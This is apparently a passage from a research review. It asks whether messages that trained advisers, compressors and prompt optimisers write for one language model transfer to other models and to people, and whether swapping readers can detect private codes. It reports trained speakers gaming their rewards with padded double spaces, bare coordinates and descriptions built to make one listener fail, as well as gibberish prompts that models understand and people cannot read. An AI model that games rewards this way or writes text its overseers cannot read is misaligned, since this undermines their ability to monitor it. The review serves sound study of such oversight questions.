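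### A reader that cannot see the colours

A swap can fail just as completely when the speaker's words keep their ordinary meaning. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) rewarded a speaker when one listener found the target among four images and another did not. Both listeners were the same frozen model, but the second saw the images in grey, blurred, or cropped to the top right corner, depending on the version of the experiment.

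When one listener saw only grey, the speaker's description changed from "the yellow jacket with a black hood" to "yellow". When that listener's view was blurred instead, the speaker dropped the colours and wrote "a hooded jacket". On the simple clothing pictures, the disadvantaged listener's accuracy fell to chance, while the other listener could still use the descriptions. The captions were about as fluent as before, as measured by an independent language model, and their words mostly still matched the pictures.

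Suppose a tester didn't know about this training and chose the colour-blind model as the held-out reader. The transfer ratio would suggest a private code, even though "yellow" has its ordinary meaning. A human-written control would expose this false alarm, because that reader would also fail when a person described the jacket as the yellow one.

Training an adviser should rarely produce a case this extreme. When Singh and colleagues rewarded the speaker only for one listener's success, it used more colour words and named the clothing correctly more often. It specialised fully only when they rewarded it for the other listener's failure. Milder cases could still arise wherever the original reader has information that the new reader lacks.

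The study also does not cleanly show that specialised language stays accurate, because some runs degraded and no people took part. A speaker trained on coloured clothing overused "red" when moved to photographs, including for images that were not red. When Singh and colleagues rewarded the match between caption and target without distractors, the speaker sometimes named the same colour for every picture.

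### Gaps that exist before training

People may also fail to understand a model's messages even when nobody has trained the model to suit a reader. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) gave captions from an image-captioning model to a second model, which had to pick the right picture from a set of nearly identical ones. The second model did much better with these captions than with human ones, but people given the same machine captions were almost at chance. The captioner was not given the similar pictures, so it could not have tailored its captions to tell them apart.

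Someone who finetuned this captioner and tested people only afterwards would have blamed the training for a gap that was there from the start. The result is further evidence that two models can share habits that people lack.

Training with a model as the reader can make the language more useful to people. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) describes a captioner finetuned to help an image-retrieval model pick the target image from a set of distractors. On Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with rather abstract captions, people identified images better with the finetuned captions than with the original ones. The finetuned captions were plainer and more descriptive. They were also less similar to the originals, so a measure of overlap with human text would have indicated drift, even though swapping in human readers showed an improvement.

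### Recent experiments with larger models

Vision-language models with billions of parameters show both outcomes. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained Molmo, a seven-billion-parameter model, to describe objects in photographs. The listener was either an ordinary Molmo, which points at its best guess of the described object, or a version that predicts where a person would look after each word. They then tested the descriptions on a held-out model, Qwen2.5-VL, and on people, who heard them read aloud and clicked on the object.

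| Speaker | Qwen, % correct | People, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Molmo | 45.7 | 75.2 |
| Rewarded for final success, ordinary listener | 61.9 | 86.0 |
| Rewarded for moving closer, ordinary listener | 52.1 | 73.9 |
| Rewarded up to first hit, ordinary listener | 46.2 | 66.8 |
| Rewarded up to first hit, gaze listener | 54.2 | 73.3 |
| Human descriptions | 89.0 | 92.5 |

The gains from the plain reward for success carried over well to people, who gained 11 points to Qwen's 16. Qwen gained more points than people from all eight trained speakers, but it also had more room to improve because it started much further below its score with human descriptions. That difference cannot explain why the last three trained speakers in the table helped Qwen and harmed people, though for two of them people's losses were under two points and may be chance.

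The eight-point loss is harder to dismiss. Training rewarded that speaker for each word up to the one at which the listener first pointed at the right object, so the speaker learned to stop early. In one example, the untrained model mentioned a pink shirt and short brown hair, while the trained speaker wrote only "Man".

Qwen's average score hid the damage because it combined a ten-point rise on photographs with a single obvious object and an eight-point fall on photographs where the target was a person. People's scores stayed level on the first set and fell by 16 points on the second. A tester who broke Qwen's results down by type of photograph would have seen a warning of the damage.

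Much of this loss comes from vagueness rather than a code, since "man" was true and had its usual meaning. The reward had reinforced a lucky early guess. The speaker also gave bare coordinates in 0.8% of its descriptions, which Molmo can interpret because it was trained to point. This is interface gaming, but it is too rare to explain the result.

The speaker rewarded for moving the listener's guess closer put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to point correctly. Some of the spaces fell inside words and garbled the speech people heard. The spaces may well be a way of gaming the reward, but people might have understood the written text better, so part of the measured loss could come from presenting the descriptions as speech.

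Other recent speakers have developed conventions that people can follow. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained speakers in simulated games where the same four images recur. Training favoured the shortest description that the model listener understood. In games with people, the descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by about 15%. The trends were similar when GPT-5-mini was the listener.

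These short descriptions are conventions, but people could learn them because they had seen the earlier rounds and the correct answers. A new reader who received only a late message might fail for lack of that history, giving the tester another false alarm. A swap therefore has to give the new reader both the unchanged message and whatever context the original reader had.

Of these games, the one closest to the adviser's task uses text instead of pictures. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarise a passage for a frozen model, which then answered a question from the summary alone. Without a length penalty, the summaries grew from about half the passage's length to more than 70% of it and copied more of its wording. Under a heavy penalty, they became telegraphic, dropping function words such as "the" and "of".

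Neither change shows that the summaries had become private. Copied text should be useful to any reader. In a separate test, removing such common words from the passages only slightly reduced the frozen model's accuracy. Clipped text might work almost as well for another reader, or it might depend on how that model fills the gaps. Stöpler and colleagues tested the summaries only on the model that supplied the reward, so their experiment does not show which is true.

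## Advisers and compressors tested on other language models

Unlike Stöpler and colleagues, several teams have given a trained module's text to models other than the one that supplied the reward. The work of Asawa and colleagues is the closest to ordinary practice. They trained advisers for translation, tax calculations and software repairs as well as reviews.

Moving one of these advisers to a new reader takes no training. The advice goes into the same prompt template, and a different model receives the prompt. Part of the motive is to save money, since a customer can train the adviser with a cheap reader and then use it with an expensive one.

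Like the tax adviser, the software adviser responds to the reader's work. The reader takes five actions at a time, and the adviser receives the results before it writes again. This leaves only translation and reviews as strict reader swaps.

In the table, the baseline is always the same reader working without advice.

| Task and measure | Reader | Without advice | With advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
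| Tax problems, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini (original) | 64.8 | 76.8 | 12.0 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 | 18.4 |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini (original) | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |
| Review length, reward from 0 to 1 | GPT-4o mini (original) | – | about 0.94 | – |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.836 | 0.403 |
| Software repairs, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash (original) | – | – | 4.7 saved |
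| | Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 5.4 saved |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 saved |

On tax problems, the new reader gained more than the original, for a transfer ratio of 1.53. The difference of 6.4 percentage points may be small in practice. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, used 25 test problems, on which that difference would be fewer than two problems. A stronger model may also be better at revising its work once someone has pointed out a mistake.

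The software adviser received no reward if the bug remained. If the bug was fixed, the reward rose from 0.5 towards 1 as the number of steps fell, so a repair in eight steps earned 0.9. GPT-5 saved only one step, but it had needed only about eight to begin with, and it repaired as many bugs as before.

### The translation scores worked through

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with very little written material. Each prompt contains a passage to translate into English and sample translations of its words and phrases, taken from a single book. The chrF score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the character sequences in the result match those in a reference translation.

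Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 0.39 of the original reader's gain and GPT-5 kept 0.13. These raw transfer ratios look low, but both models started much higher than GPT-4o mini and had less room to improve. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same reference materials that the models receive scored 51.6, which gives a rough idea of how much room they had.

| Reader | Gain | Transfer ratio | Distance to 51.6 | Share of distance closed | Gain at GPT-4o mini's share |
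|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.7 | – | 18.5 | 0.69 | 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.39 | 11.4 | 0.43 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 5.4 | 0.30 | 3.7 |

The last column shows what each reader would have gained if it had closed 69% of its own headroom, as GPT-4o mini did. GPT-5 gained 11.1 points less than GPT-4o mini. By this estimate, its smaller headroom accounts for 9.0 of those points (about four fifths) and leaves 2.1 unexplained. Claude Haiku gained 7.8 points less than GPT-4o mini, of which headroom accounts for 4.9 (a little over three fifths) and leaves 2.9 unexplained.

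These fractions depend heavily on the 51.6, which is a reference point and not a true ceiling. A fluent speaker might well score higher than someone who learned the language from a book, and a model could score higher by happening to choose the same words as the reference. If the ceiling were 100, headroom would explain only 17% of Claude's loss and 22% of GPT-5's. The true ceiling is presumably between 51.6 and 100, since even a good translation can differ from the reference in its wording.

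The adviser may instead have done the translating itself, which would explain the results without headroom or a private code. In the 2025 version of the paper, Asawa and colleagues report that the translation adviser often wrote several complete translations for the reader to pick from, which they call over-advising. If the adviser in the later experiments did the same, the final score would depend mainly on how good those candidates were, and all readers would score about the same with advice, whatever they scored without it. The three readers' scores were 13.1 points apart without advice and 2.7 points apart with it. If this explanation is right, GPT-5's low ratio is a false alarm, because a finished English sentence is far from a private code. Scoring the adviser's candidate translations directly, without a reader, would test it.

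The choice of baseline probably matters less here than in some of the other studies. In a separate run with a Llama model as the adviser, GPT-4o mini scored 33.2 with no advice, 32.6 with advice from the untrained adviser and 42.5 with advice from the trained one. Untrained advice did not help the original reader, though it might have helped or harmed the other readers.

### Tailored and interpretable

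Asawa and colleagues conclude from these transfers that a trained adviser "provides the greatest gains for the student model it was trained with", where the student is the reader. They also conclude that the advice must be interpretable, since models from other companies can use it too.

The translation scores fit the claim about tailoring, but the tax result and Gemini 3 Pro's software result count against it in raw terms. GPT-5's single saved step fits the claim, though GPT-5 had few steps to save. The reviews fit it moderately well. A reward of 0.94 corresponds to a review about 6% longer or shorter than the user wants, and 0.836 to one about 20% off. The 2025 version reports a reward of about 0.47 for GPT-4o mini without useful guidance. Using that baseline, the transfer ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 0.86. That version also reports rewards of about 0.90 for GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and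 Claude Sonnet 4, so there is no loss for tailoring to explain.

Some of Claude's 20% could come from the adviser adjusting its numbers to suit GPT-4o mini, the kind of drift illustrated earlier with invented figures. The published examples show no such adjustment. For Alex, who likes 1,000-word reviews, the trained adviser specified 1,000 words. Claude may instead follow word counts less strictly than GPT-4o mini does. A tester could easily check this by giving both models a plain instruction with the right number, since this is one of the rare tasks where anyone can write the control message.

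There is good evidence that other models can interpret the advice. It covers readers from three companies, and Asawa and colleagues also report that the translation advice transferred strongly to a large Qwen model, which they chose because it had probably seen more Chinese in training. The published messages are also clear. Before training, the software adviser answered one bug report with a four-part plan and sample code. After training, it told the reader to search the code for the word "statistics" and gave the command, which any programmer would understand.

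But they did not test whether people could use the advice. Success with GPT, Claude and Qwen does not guarantee that people could, and a few legible examples cannot rule out pragmatic drift. Over-advising makes serious drift less likely here, because the trained advice for Matei's review of *Frankenstein* includes a complete 11-word sample review. Any reader, including a person, could copy it and earn 0.91.

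### Compressed prompts and summaries

In an early experiment of this kind, *Discrete Prompt Compression with Reinforcement Learning* (Jung and Kim, 2023) trained a small network to decide whether to keep or delete each token of an instruction. The frozen reader answered both the full and the shortened instruction. If the two answers were similar enough, the network's reward was the fraction of tokens removed. Otherwise, it received a penalty. Jung and Kim left grammar out of the reward because earlier research had found that effective prompts are often gibberish to people.

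The network turned "Identify the odd one out." into "Ident odd one". It removed a little over a fifth of the tokens with GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, as the original reader. Jung and Kim then gave the shortened instructions to larger models and asked ChatGPT to choose between each model's answers to the short and full versions. A 50% win rate would mean no loss. Answers to the short version won 47% to 49% of the time with GPT2-XL, depending on the test set. They won 43.7% of the time with Falcon, 44.8% with FLAN-T5-XXL, 47.3% with Llama 2 and 49.8% with GPT-3.5.

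Text that had clearly lost its grammar still worked on other models, and it worked best on the strongest. This is not very surprising, because a module that can only delete text has little room to build a code, much like the speakers that had to choose among human captions. "Ident odd one" still contains the words that matter. The baseline is also the full instruction, so the experiment measures how much the shortening preserved, not what the training added.

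In *Less Is More*, Cui, Weng and colleagues (2025) gave their module more freedom. It reads a question and five Wikipedia passages, about 700 tokens in total, and writes a summary of about 30 to 50 tokens. A frozen Qwen model with 14 billion parameters then answers the question from the summary. They first trained the module to imitate summaries by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, and then trained it on whether Qwen's answers were right. After training, they gave the module's summaries to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

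This is one of the cleanest reader swaps with language models, because the new reader comes from a different model family and the untrained module's scores are available for both readers. The two readers started within about 1.3 points of each other on all four question sets, so differences in room for improvement hardly matter. The gains below are in percentage points of exactly correct answers.

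| Question set | Gain, Qwen (original) | Gain, Llama | Transfer ratio | Ratio for the reward stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 9.1 | 8.1 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| TriviaQA | 7.6 | 7.3 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| HotpotQA | 6.3 | 5.3 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 10.8 | 10.5 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Over the whole training, Llama gained almost as much as Qwen. But part of that gain came from the imitation stage, and interface gaming would come mainly from the stage that rewarded Qwen's success. Cui and colleagues also report scores with both readers for a compressor trained by imitation alone, and the last column uses those scores as the baseline. On the two sets of simple factual questions, Llama gained slightly more from the reward stage than Qwen did. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, Llama gained about 70% as much as Qwen.

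The ratio for 2WikiMultihopQA arises partly because Llama had already gained more than Qwen from the imitation stage and had less left to gain from the reward stage. That doesn't explain the difference on HotpotQA, where both readers scored about 28.9 after imitation and the reward stage then raised Qwen to 33.7 and Llama to 32.2. Some of the benefit there may be specific to Qwen, but only 1.4 points.

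Summaries can transfer well to another reader without being faithful to the passages. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen answered 36.7% of questions correctly from the summaries and 29.6% from the five full passages. The module may have selected the right material and removed distractions, or it may have worked out the answer and written it down, whether or not the passages supported it. Any reader can use a written answer, so swapping readers would give equally good results in both cases. Telling them apart requires comparing the summaries with the passages.

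### Search agents and query rewriters

A search agent has even less room for a code if its messages are documents that other people wrote. *QAgent* (2025) describes a three-billion-parameter model that writes search queries and passes the retrieved passages to a reader. In training, the agent was rewarded first for its own answers and then for those of a separate frozen model of the same size.

With that frozen reader, the average share of correct answers rose from 24.8% before training to 26.6% after the first stage and 29.2% after the second. With a larger, seven-billion-parameter reader from the same family, it rose from 27.0% to 29.8% and then 31.9%. The transfer ratio is 1.13 for the whole training and 0.82 for the second stage, when the frozen reader supplied the reward. This is a mild test because both readers come from the same family, but the result is what one would expect when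 the module can only choose among messages that are ordinary encyclopedia text.

In the same experiments, Search-R1, an agent trained only on its own answers, got 28.9% right when it read the documents itself. When the frozen three-billion-parameter model read the same documents, the figure fell to 24.6%, barely above the 23.9% that this model reached with a plain search for the question. (Two of the five results behind the 24.6% are identical to the last digit, which may be a copying error, so the size of the fall is uncertain.) Search-R1 had probably become better at extracting answers from documents, a skill that giving its documents to another model does not transfer. A tester who saw only these numbers might suspect a private code instead, but the documents came from Wikipedia, so Search-R1 could not have hidden a code in them. *QAgent* supports the first explanation with a separate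 test in which agents at different stages of training all read the same passage, and the agent that had trained on its own answers did best.

The loan summaries in *MONA* showed a similar effect. This effect can arise whenever a tester separates the part that writes from the part that reads in a model trained to do a whole task.

There is less published evidence for query rewriters. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) presents a rewriter trained by reinforcement learning to rephrase questions in many languages before another model answers them. On a set of school mathematics problems, it helped several answering models without retraining. This is the expected result if the rewriter makes questions clearer, since a clearer question should help any model that reads it.

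### When training for the new reader works better

Some studies compare a transferred module with one trained for the new reader from the start. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Experience Retrieval*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write guidance for mathematics problems. Each piece of guidance contains an analysis of the problem, advice from past attempts and a step-by-step plan. The original reader was a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the new reader was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1.

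On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, the guidance raised the new reader's score by a relative 27.9%. Guidance from a module trained with that reader raised it by 44.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that optimising for one reader limits portability, and list this design trade-off among the paper's limitations.

Relative gains are awkward here because they make improvements from a low score look large. The original reader rose from 38.0% to 46.0%, a gain of 8.0 percentage points, or 21% in relative terms. The new reader started at 24.3%, so its relative gain of 27.9% is about 6.8 points. Dividing the new reader's gain by the original reader's gives a transfer ratio of about 0.85, which is high. The module trained for the new reader raised its score by 10.9 points, so the transferred module achieved about 62% of that gain.

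The 0.85 concerns how much of the benefit depends on the original reader, while the 0.62 shows how much a customer gives up by not retraining. The 0.62 would be below 1 even for completely honest advice if the readers make different mistakes. *ExpHarness* (2026) reports a similar shortfall for a module that stores lessons from past attempts. When the module was moved from a large reader to a small one, it did worse than a module trained for the small reader.

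Readers can also need different advice for reasons unrelated to training. *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (2025) studied plans that models wrote for themselves and for each other. A larger model's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.2% when it followed its own plan. Small models had mixed results with their own plans, and did better with simple statements of purpose than with complex instructions. If a reward led a module to write elaborate plans for a large reader, those plans might well fail with a small reader, even though every word kept its normal meaning.

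### Where transfer fails

*Prompt-R1* (2025) gives a condition that guarantees transfer for an agent that prompts a large model over several rounds. Suppose two readers respond so similarly that swapping one for the other changes any agent's expected score by at most ε per round, or Tε over T rounds. In the worst case, the swap lowers the trained agent's score by Tε and raises a rival's by the same amount, so the trained agent stays ahead with the new reader if its lead with the original one was greater than 2Tε. For example, with three rounds and an ε of 0.01, 2Tε is 0.06, so a lead of 0.10 is large enough. With an ε of 0.02, 2Tε is 0.12, and the same lead no longer guarantees that the agent stays ahead.

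The argument is sound, but it does not show whether what transfers is meaningful. It depends on the two readers responding alike, and if they also respond alike to nonsense, nonsense transfers as well as good advice does. In practice, the argument is useful as a reminder that transfer should weaken as readers become less similar.

The results of Singhal and colleagues follow that pattern. Their adviser wrote each prompt after reading ten of the model's attempts at a set of puzzles. Its prompts raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, the original reader, by 16.8 percentage points over a plain prompt. They raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a model from the same family with six times as many parameters, by 12.3 points. The prompts had little or no benefit outside the family. GPT-5 nano gained 1.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.7, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 and Gemma 4 lost 3.4.

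The adviser failed even though it had seen each new model's own attempts and could have adapted to them. This suggests that training taught it what works on gpt-oss rather than how to diagnose models in general. One of its prompts, from a different benchmark, hints at what it learned. The prompt tells the reader not to write "I guess" or "probably", to trace every step, and not to stop early. These instructions suit a model that tends to give up, and Singhal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting and chose benchmarks on which more reasoning helps it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a budget of 32,000 thinking tokens and may not have needed such encouragement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other three models outside the family also ran at a low setting.

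The results for the new readers also don't isolate the effect of training, because they are compared only with the plain prompt and not with the untrained adviser's prompts. With the original reader, the untrained adviser's prompts already scored 5.5 points higher than the plain prompt, and training added 11.3. If the untrained adviser's prompts would have lowered Gemma's score by six points, then training reduced the damage, but it did harm if those prompts would have raised the score.

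Singhal and colleagues also report results for the best of the ten prompts written for each model, and these look better. GPT-5 nano gained 8.5 points and Gemma gained 2.8. This may show that the adviser can sometimes write a useful prompt for them, but it is no longer a held-out result, because the best prompt was chosen using each model's own test scores. Even ten equally useless prompts would score differently by chance, and the best of them would appear to help.

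Some modules work better than this with models they weren't trained with. *FlowSteer* (2026) trained a director that divides a task into steps and assigns them to a model, using gpt-oss-120b to carry out the steps. The director improved all six models it was tried with, by an average of 8.1 points on familiar kinds of task and 11.0 on unfamiliar ones. It revises its plan as results come in, so each model received different instructions. Singhal and colleagues' adviser also had information about each new reader, but it wrote its prompt once and got no feedback on whether the prompt worked.

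## Prompts that other models can use and people cannot read

The prompts from Singhal and colleagues' adviser were in plain English but failed outside the gpt-oss family. Conversely, some strings that look like nonsense to people work on models from several companies. If a module wrote such strings, a tester who swapped in only other models would find a high transfer ratio and miss the drift.

The clearest cases come from prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for the text that makes a frozen model perform best on a task. This is a simpler version of training an adviser, because it usually produces one fixed prompt for the whole task instead of a message for each request.

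### How a search arrives at gibberish

In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose a prompt of two or five tokens. In one task, the frozen reader was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that fills in blanks. It received a sentence from a film review, then the prompt, then a blank, and its answer was whichever of "great" and "terrible" it gave the higher probability. The reward was the probability of the right word minus that of the wrong one, scaled up when the answer was correct. After training, Deng and colleagues kept the prompt and discarded the network.

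This reward, like an adviser's, does not favour English. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives roughly 3 × 10²³ five-token strings, nearly all of them nonsense. The best string would be a sensible instruction only if every nonsensical one did worse, and there is no reason to expect that.

RoBERTa-large classified 92.5% of the sentences correctly with the five-token prompts and 82.8% with a human-written prompt. In another task, GPT-2 had to change the sentiment of a review while keeping its content. One prompt the search found for this was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

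Deng and colleagues then restricted the search to fluent text. This cut the prompts' perplexity, a measure of how little probability a language model assigns to a text, from about 254,000 to 82. But the score for keeping the review's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Human-written prompts averaged 64.2, so much of that loss came from the restricted search rather than from using English. One of the fluent prompts was "I love my life (", which is readable but doesn't look like a request to rewrite a review.

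The gibberish also worked on other models. Deng and colleagues tested two-token prompts for the film reviews on models from Meta's RoBERTa and OpenAI's GPT-2 families. Prompts found on GPT-2-large scored 88.1% there and 87.8% on RoBERTa-large. Prompts found on RoBERTa-large scored 90.7% there and 78.8% on GPT-2-large. Against a baseline of about 50% for guessing, the transfer ratios are 0.99 and 0.71. Prompts transferred much less well between some other pairs. Those from a compressed version of RoBERTa scored 78.5% on that model but only 59% to 66% on the GPT-2 models. Still, RoBERTa-large scored five points higher with the prompts from GPT-2-large than with the human-written one.

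### Garbled twins of ordinary prompts

Chat models respond to gibberish too. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, answer each of 100 ordinary prompts 100 times. For each prompt, they then searched for a different string that would make Vicuna as likely as possible to give the same answers. The search began with GPT-4's guess at the original prompt and replaced tokens one by one, using Vicuna's gradients to find candidate replacements.

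The search produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" for the prompt "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", was clear but reproduced Vicuna's behaviour less closely, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original of 16.3, compared with 4.4 for the garbled string.

Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 garbled prompts to 14 models, including Vicuna itself, and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna's responses got the top rating for 71 prompts, Gemini Pro's for 75, GPT-3.5's for 63, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Sonnet's for 54. Claude 3 Haiku, with 36, was the only model to get the top rating for fewer than half the prompts.

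These ratings overstate how much of the transfer comes from gibberish. The search started from readable guesses, so many of the strings keep their main words. "Name two ways to aerate soil." became "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", and a gardener could probably guess what to answer. Melamed and colleagues did not test people, so the claim that people cannot understand the prompts rests on how the prompts look. They found that replacing a single token usually changed a model's output more in a garbled prompt than in an ordinary one. The odd tokens therefore matter to the model used in the search, but Gemini may have worked from "aerate soil" alone.

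*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) gives further evidence that models can extract content from such text. Its method searches for unnatural strings that models can translate back into the original sentence. Models fine-tuned on unnatural versions of instruction data did about as well as those trained on the ordinary versions.

### Where optimised prompts failed to transfer

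Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) got a less favourable result in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* They used AutoPrompt, another gradient-guided search, to find five-token prompts that make a model complete facts, such as the city where Dante was born. They searched for one prompt for each of 41 relations and tried the prompts on 15 models.

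Prompts found on BERT-base, an early Google model, let it complete 50.1% of the facts. Averaged over all 15 models, the same prompts scored 26.9%, no better than always giving the most common answer for each relation. But this average understates the transfer, because some of the models did poorly at the task with any prompt. GPT-2 scored only 11.4% even with prompts found on GPT-2. Gains over human-written prompts are a fairer measure of transfer.

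| Reader | Human-written prompts, % | Prompts found on BERT-base, % | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (original) | 34.8 | 50.1 | 15.3 | – |
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 47.0 | 11.2 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 37.8 | 6.2 | 0.40 |
| T5-large | 28.2 | 32.3 | 4.1 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 18.3 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| BART-large | 27.1 | 26.7 | −0.3 | −0.02 |

The average gain across all 14 other models was 4.1 points, a transfer ratio of 0.27. So most of the benefit was specific to BERT, but some transferred to models of quite different design.

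Rakotonirina and colleagues improved transfer by using two models in the search, one to propose tokens and the other to choose among them. Prompts found with BERT-base proposing and T5-large choosing averaged 27.4% accuracy on the 13 models not used in the search, compared with 24.7% for prompts found on BERT-base alone. But with T5-large proposing and GPT-2-medium choosing, the prompts transferred worse than those found on either model alone.

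The better prompts contained more real English words (86% compared with 82%) and depended somewhat less on word order. Real words may help because AutoPrompt can join fragments into non-words such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split into different tokens. But pairing BERT-base with GPT-2-medium produced even more real words and hardly improved transfer. The better prompts were also less similar in meaning to human-written prompts than BERT-base's own, so they transferred better without describing the task better.

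### Why the early studies disagree

The tasks differ in how much a prompt has to convey. A prompt for sorting film reviews only has to push the reader towards judging them, and there are just two possible answers. A prompt for completing facts has to specify one of 41 relations, and the answer can be any of thousands of words. The garbled prompts of Melamed and colleagues had to convey even more, but they started from sentences that already contained the information.

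Tokenization is another likely reason. RoBERTa uses nearly the same token vocabulary as GPT-2, so each splits a string found on the other into the same tokens. BERT and T5 each have their own vocabulary, so T5 may split a string of fragments found on BERT into quite different tokens.

Model size does not explain the disagreement. Deng and colleagues found that prompts from small models usually worked on larger ones, while prompts from large models often failed on smaller ones. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite in the Pythia family.

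How the prompt is written seems to matter more. *DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods on film reviews, moving prompts from Vicuna to OpenAI's larger DaVinci-003. Incoherent prompts from a gradient-based search lost 6.9 percentage points in the move, while fluent instructions written by Vicuna lost 0.1. On three other tasks, the fluent instructions scored between 5.6 and 15.3 points higher on DaVinci-003 than on Vicuna, but DaVinci-003 might have done better with any prompt. The film-review test moved both kinds of prompt between the same two models, so coherent text does appear to transfer better.

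### Prompt transfer between current models

Many recent optimisers ask a language model to write and revise the prompt, which generally keeps it readable, but these prompts still don't transfer reliably between models. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts for chess puzzles on eight models from several companies. The prompts consisted mostly of chess advice, worked examples and formatting rules. The researchers then gave the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, to each of the other seven. The transferred prompt did better than a one-sentence starting prompt in 31 of the 49 pairings, worse in 16 and the same in two.

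The prompt that gave its own model the largest gain was found on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and it harmed five of the seven other models. A prompt found on Jev 1.13, a much weaker model that can only pick from a list of legal moves, helped all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6% of puzzles solved, more than any optimiser achieved on that model directly. Anyone can read chess advice, so most of the failures to transfer are probably false alarms and not signs of a private code. Transfer also looks worse because Lesort and colleagues picked each model's prompt by its score on the test puzzles, which inflates the gain on that model but not on the others.

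*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports a larger loss on a geometry task. Prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 raised that model's score from 62.5% to 97.0%, but raised GPT-4.1's only from 43.0% to 52.0% and Llama 3.3's from 72.5% to 75.5%, giving transfer ratios of 0.26 and 0.09. GPT-4.1 started lower than DeepSeek-V3, so a lack of headroom cannot explain its low ratio. In *APO-DD* (2026), which concerns separating interleaved conversations, Gemma 4 performed worse with some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B than with the starting prompt.

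Other prompts transferred better. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) presents a method for finding prompts for questions about images. Prompts it found on three other models scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher on a new reader than a prompt that a rival method had tuned on that reader. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searches for prompts that make creative writing more varied. On a small Qwen model, prompts found on Llama and Mistral increased variety about two thirds as much as Qwen's own prompts did.

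Some of this variation occurs even without optimisation. According to the literature review in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), models rank ordinary prompts differently, and the best template for one model is often not the best for another in the same family. A tester who sees a low ratio therefore needs the human-written control even when the held-out reader is from the same family as the original.

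Searching directly over tokens can also produce text that works on one member of a model family and not another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes suffixes optimised to make a model answer in German. A suffix found on Gemma 2 2B worked on 90% of the training prompts with that model, on 65% with an older Gemma of the same size and on 5% with Gemma 2 9B. A suffix found on Llama 3.2 3B worked 95% of the time on both that model and the 1B version. Swapping the reader for another model in the same family can therefore sometimes detect text that depends on the original reader, but not reliably.

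A prompt can also become terse and remain usable by models other than the one it was shortened for. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) cut the worked examples in a prompt to the minimum that preserved a model's output, removing 65% of the characters on average. What remained was mostly labels and logical expressions. Some models produced shortened prompts that other models could use, and some models could use the prompts shortened for most of the others.

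### Shared training text and the independence of readers

Gibberish probably transfers between models because they learn from much of the same text. The training corpora that Rakotonirina and colleagues list overlap heavily. BERT, RoBERTa and BART all trained on English Wikipedia and the same collection of books. RoBERTa and BART also trained on OpenWebText, an imitation of the set of web pages OpenAI collected for GPT-2.

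Training text contains material that people usually skip, such as product tables, page headings, bits of code and rare names, and models learn what tends to appear with it. Melamed and colleagues mention a string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", that made the image generator DALL-E 2 produce pictures of birds. One proposed explanation is that its fragments resemble Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. Another company's model could make the same connection if it had learned those names, but most people could not.

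This explanation is an inference. None of the prompt studies above varied only the training text, and similar architectures or tokens could also produce similar responses. Some models are also trained on other models' outputs. Vicuna, the original reader in the ratings by Melamed and colleagues, is a Llama 2 model further trained on conversations that people had with ChatGPT. It was therefore closely related to Llama 2 and more loosely related to GPT-3.5.

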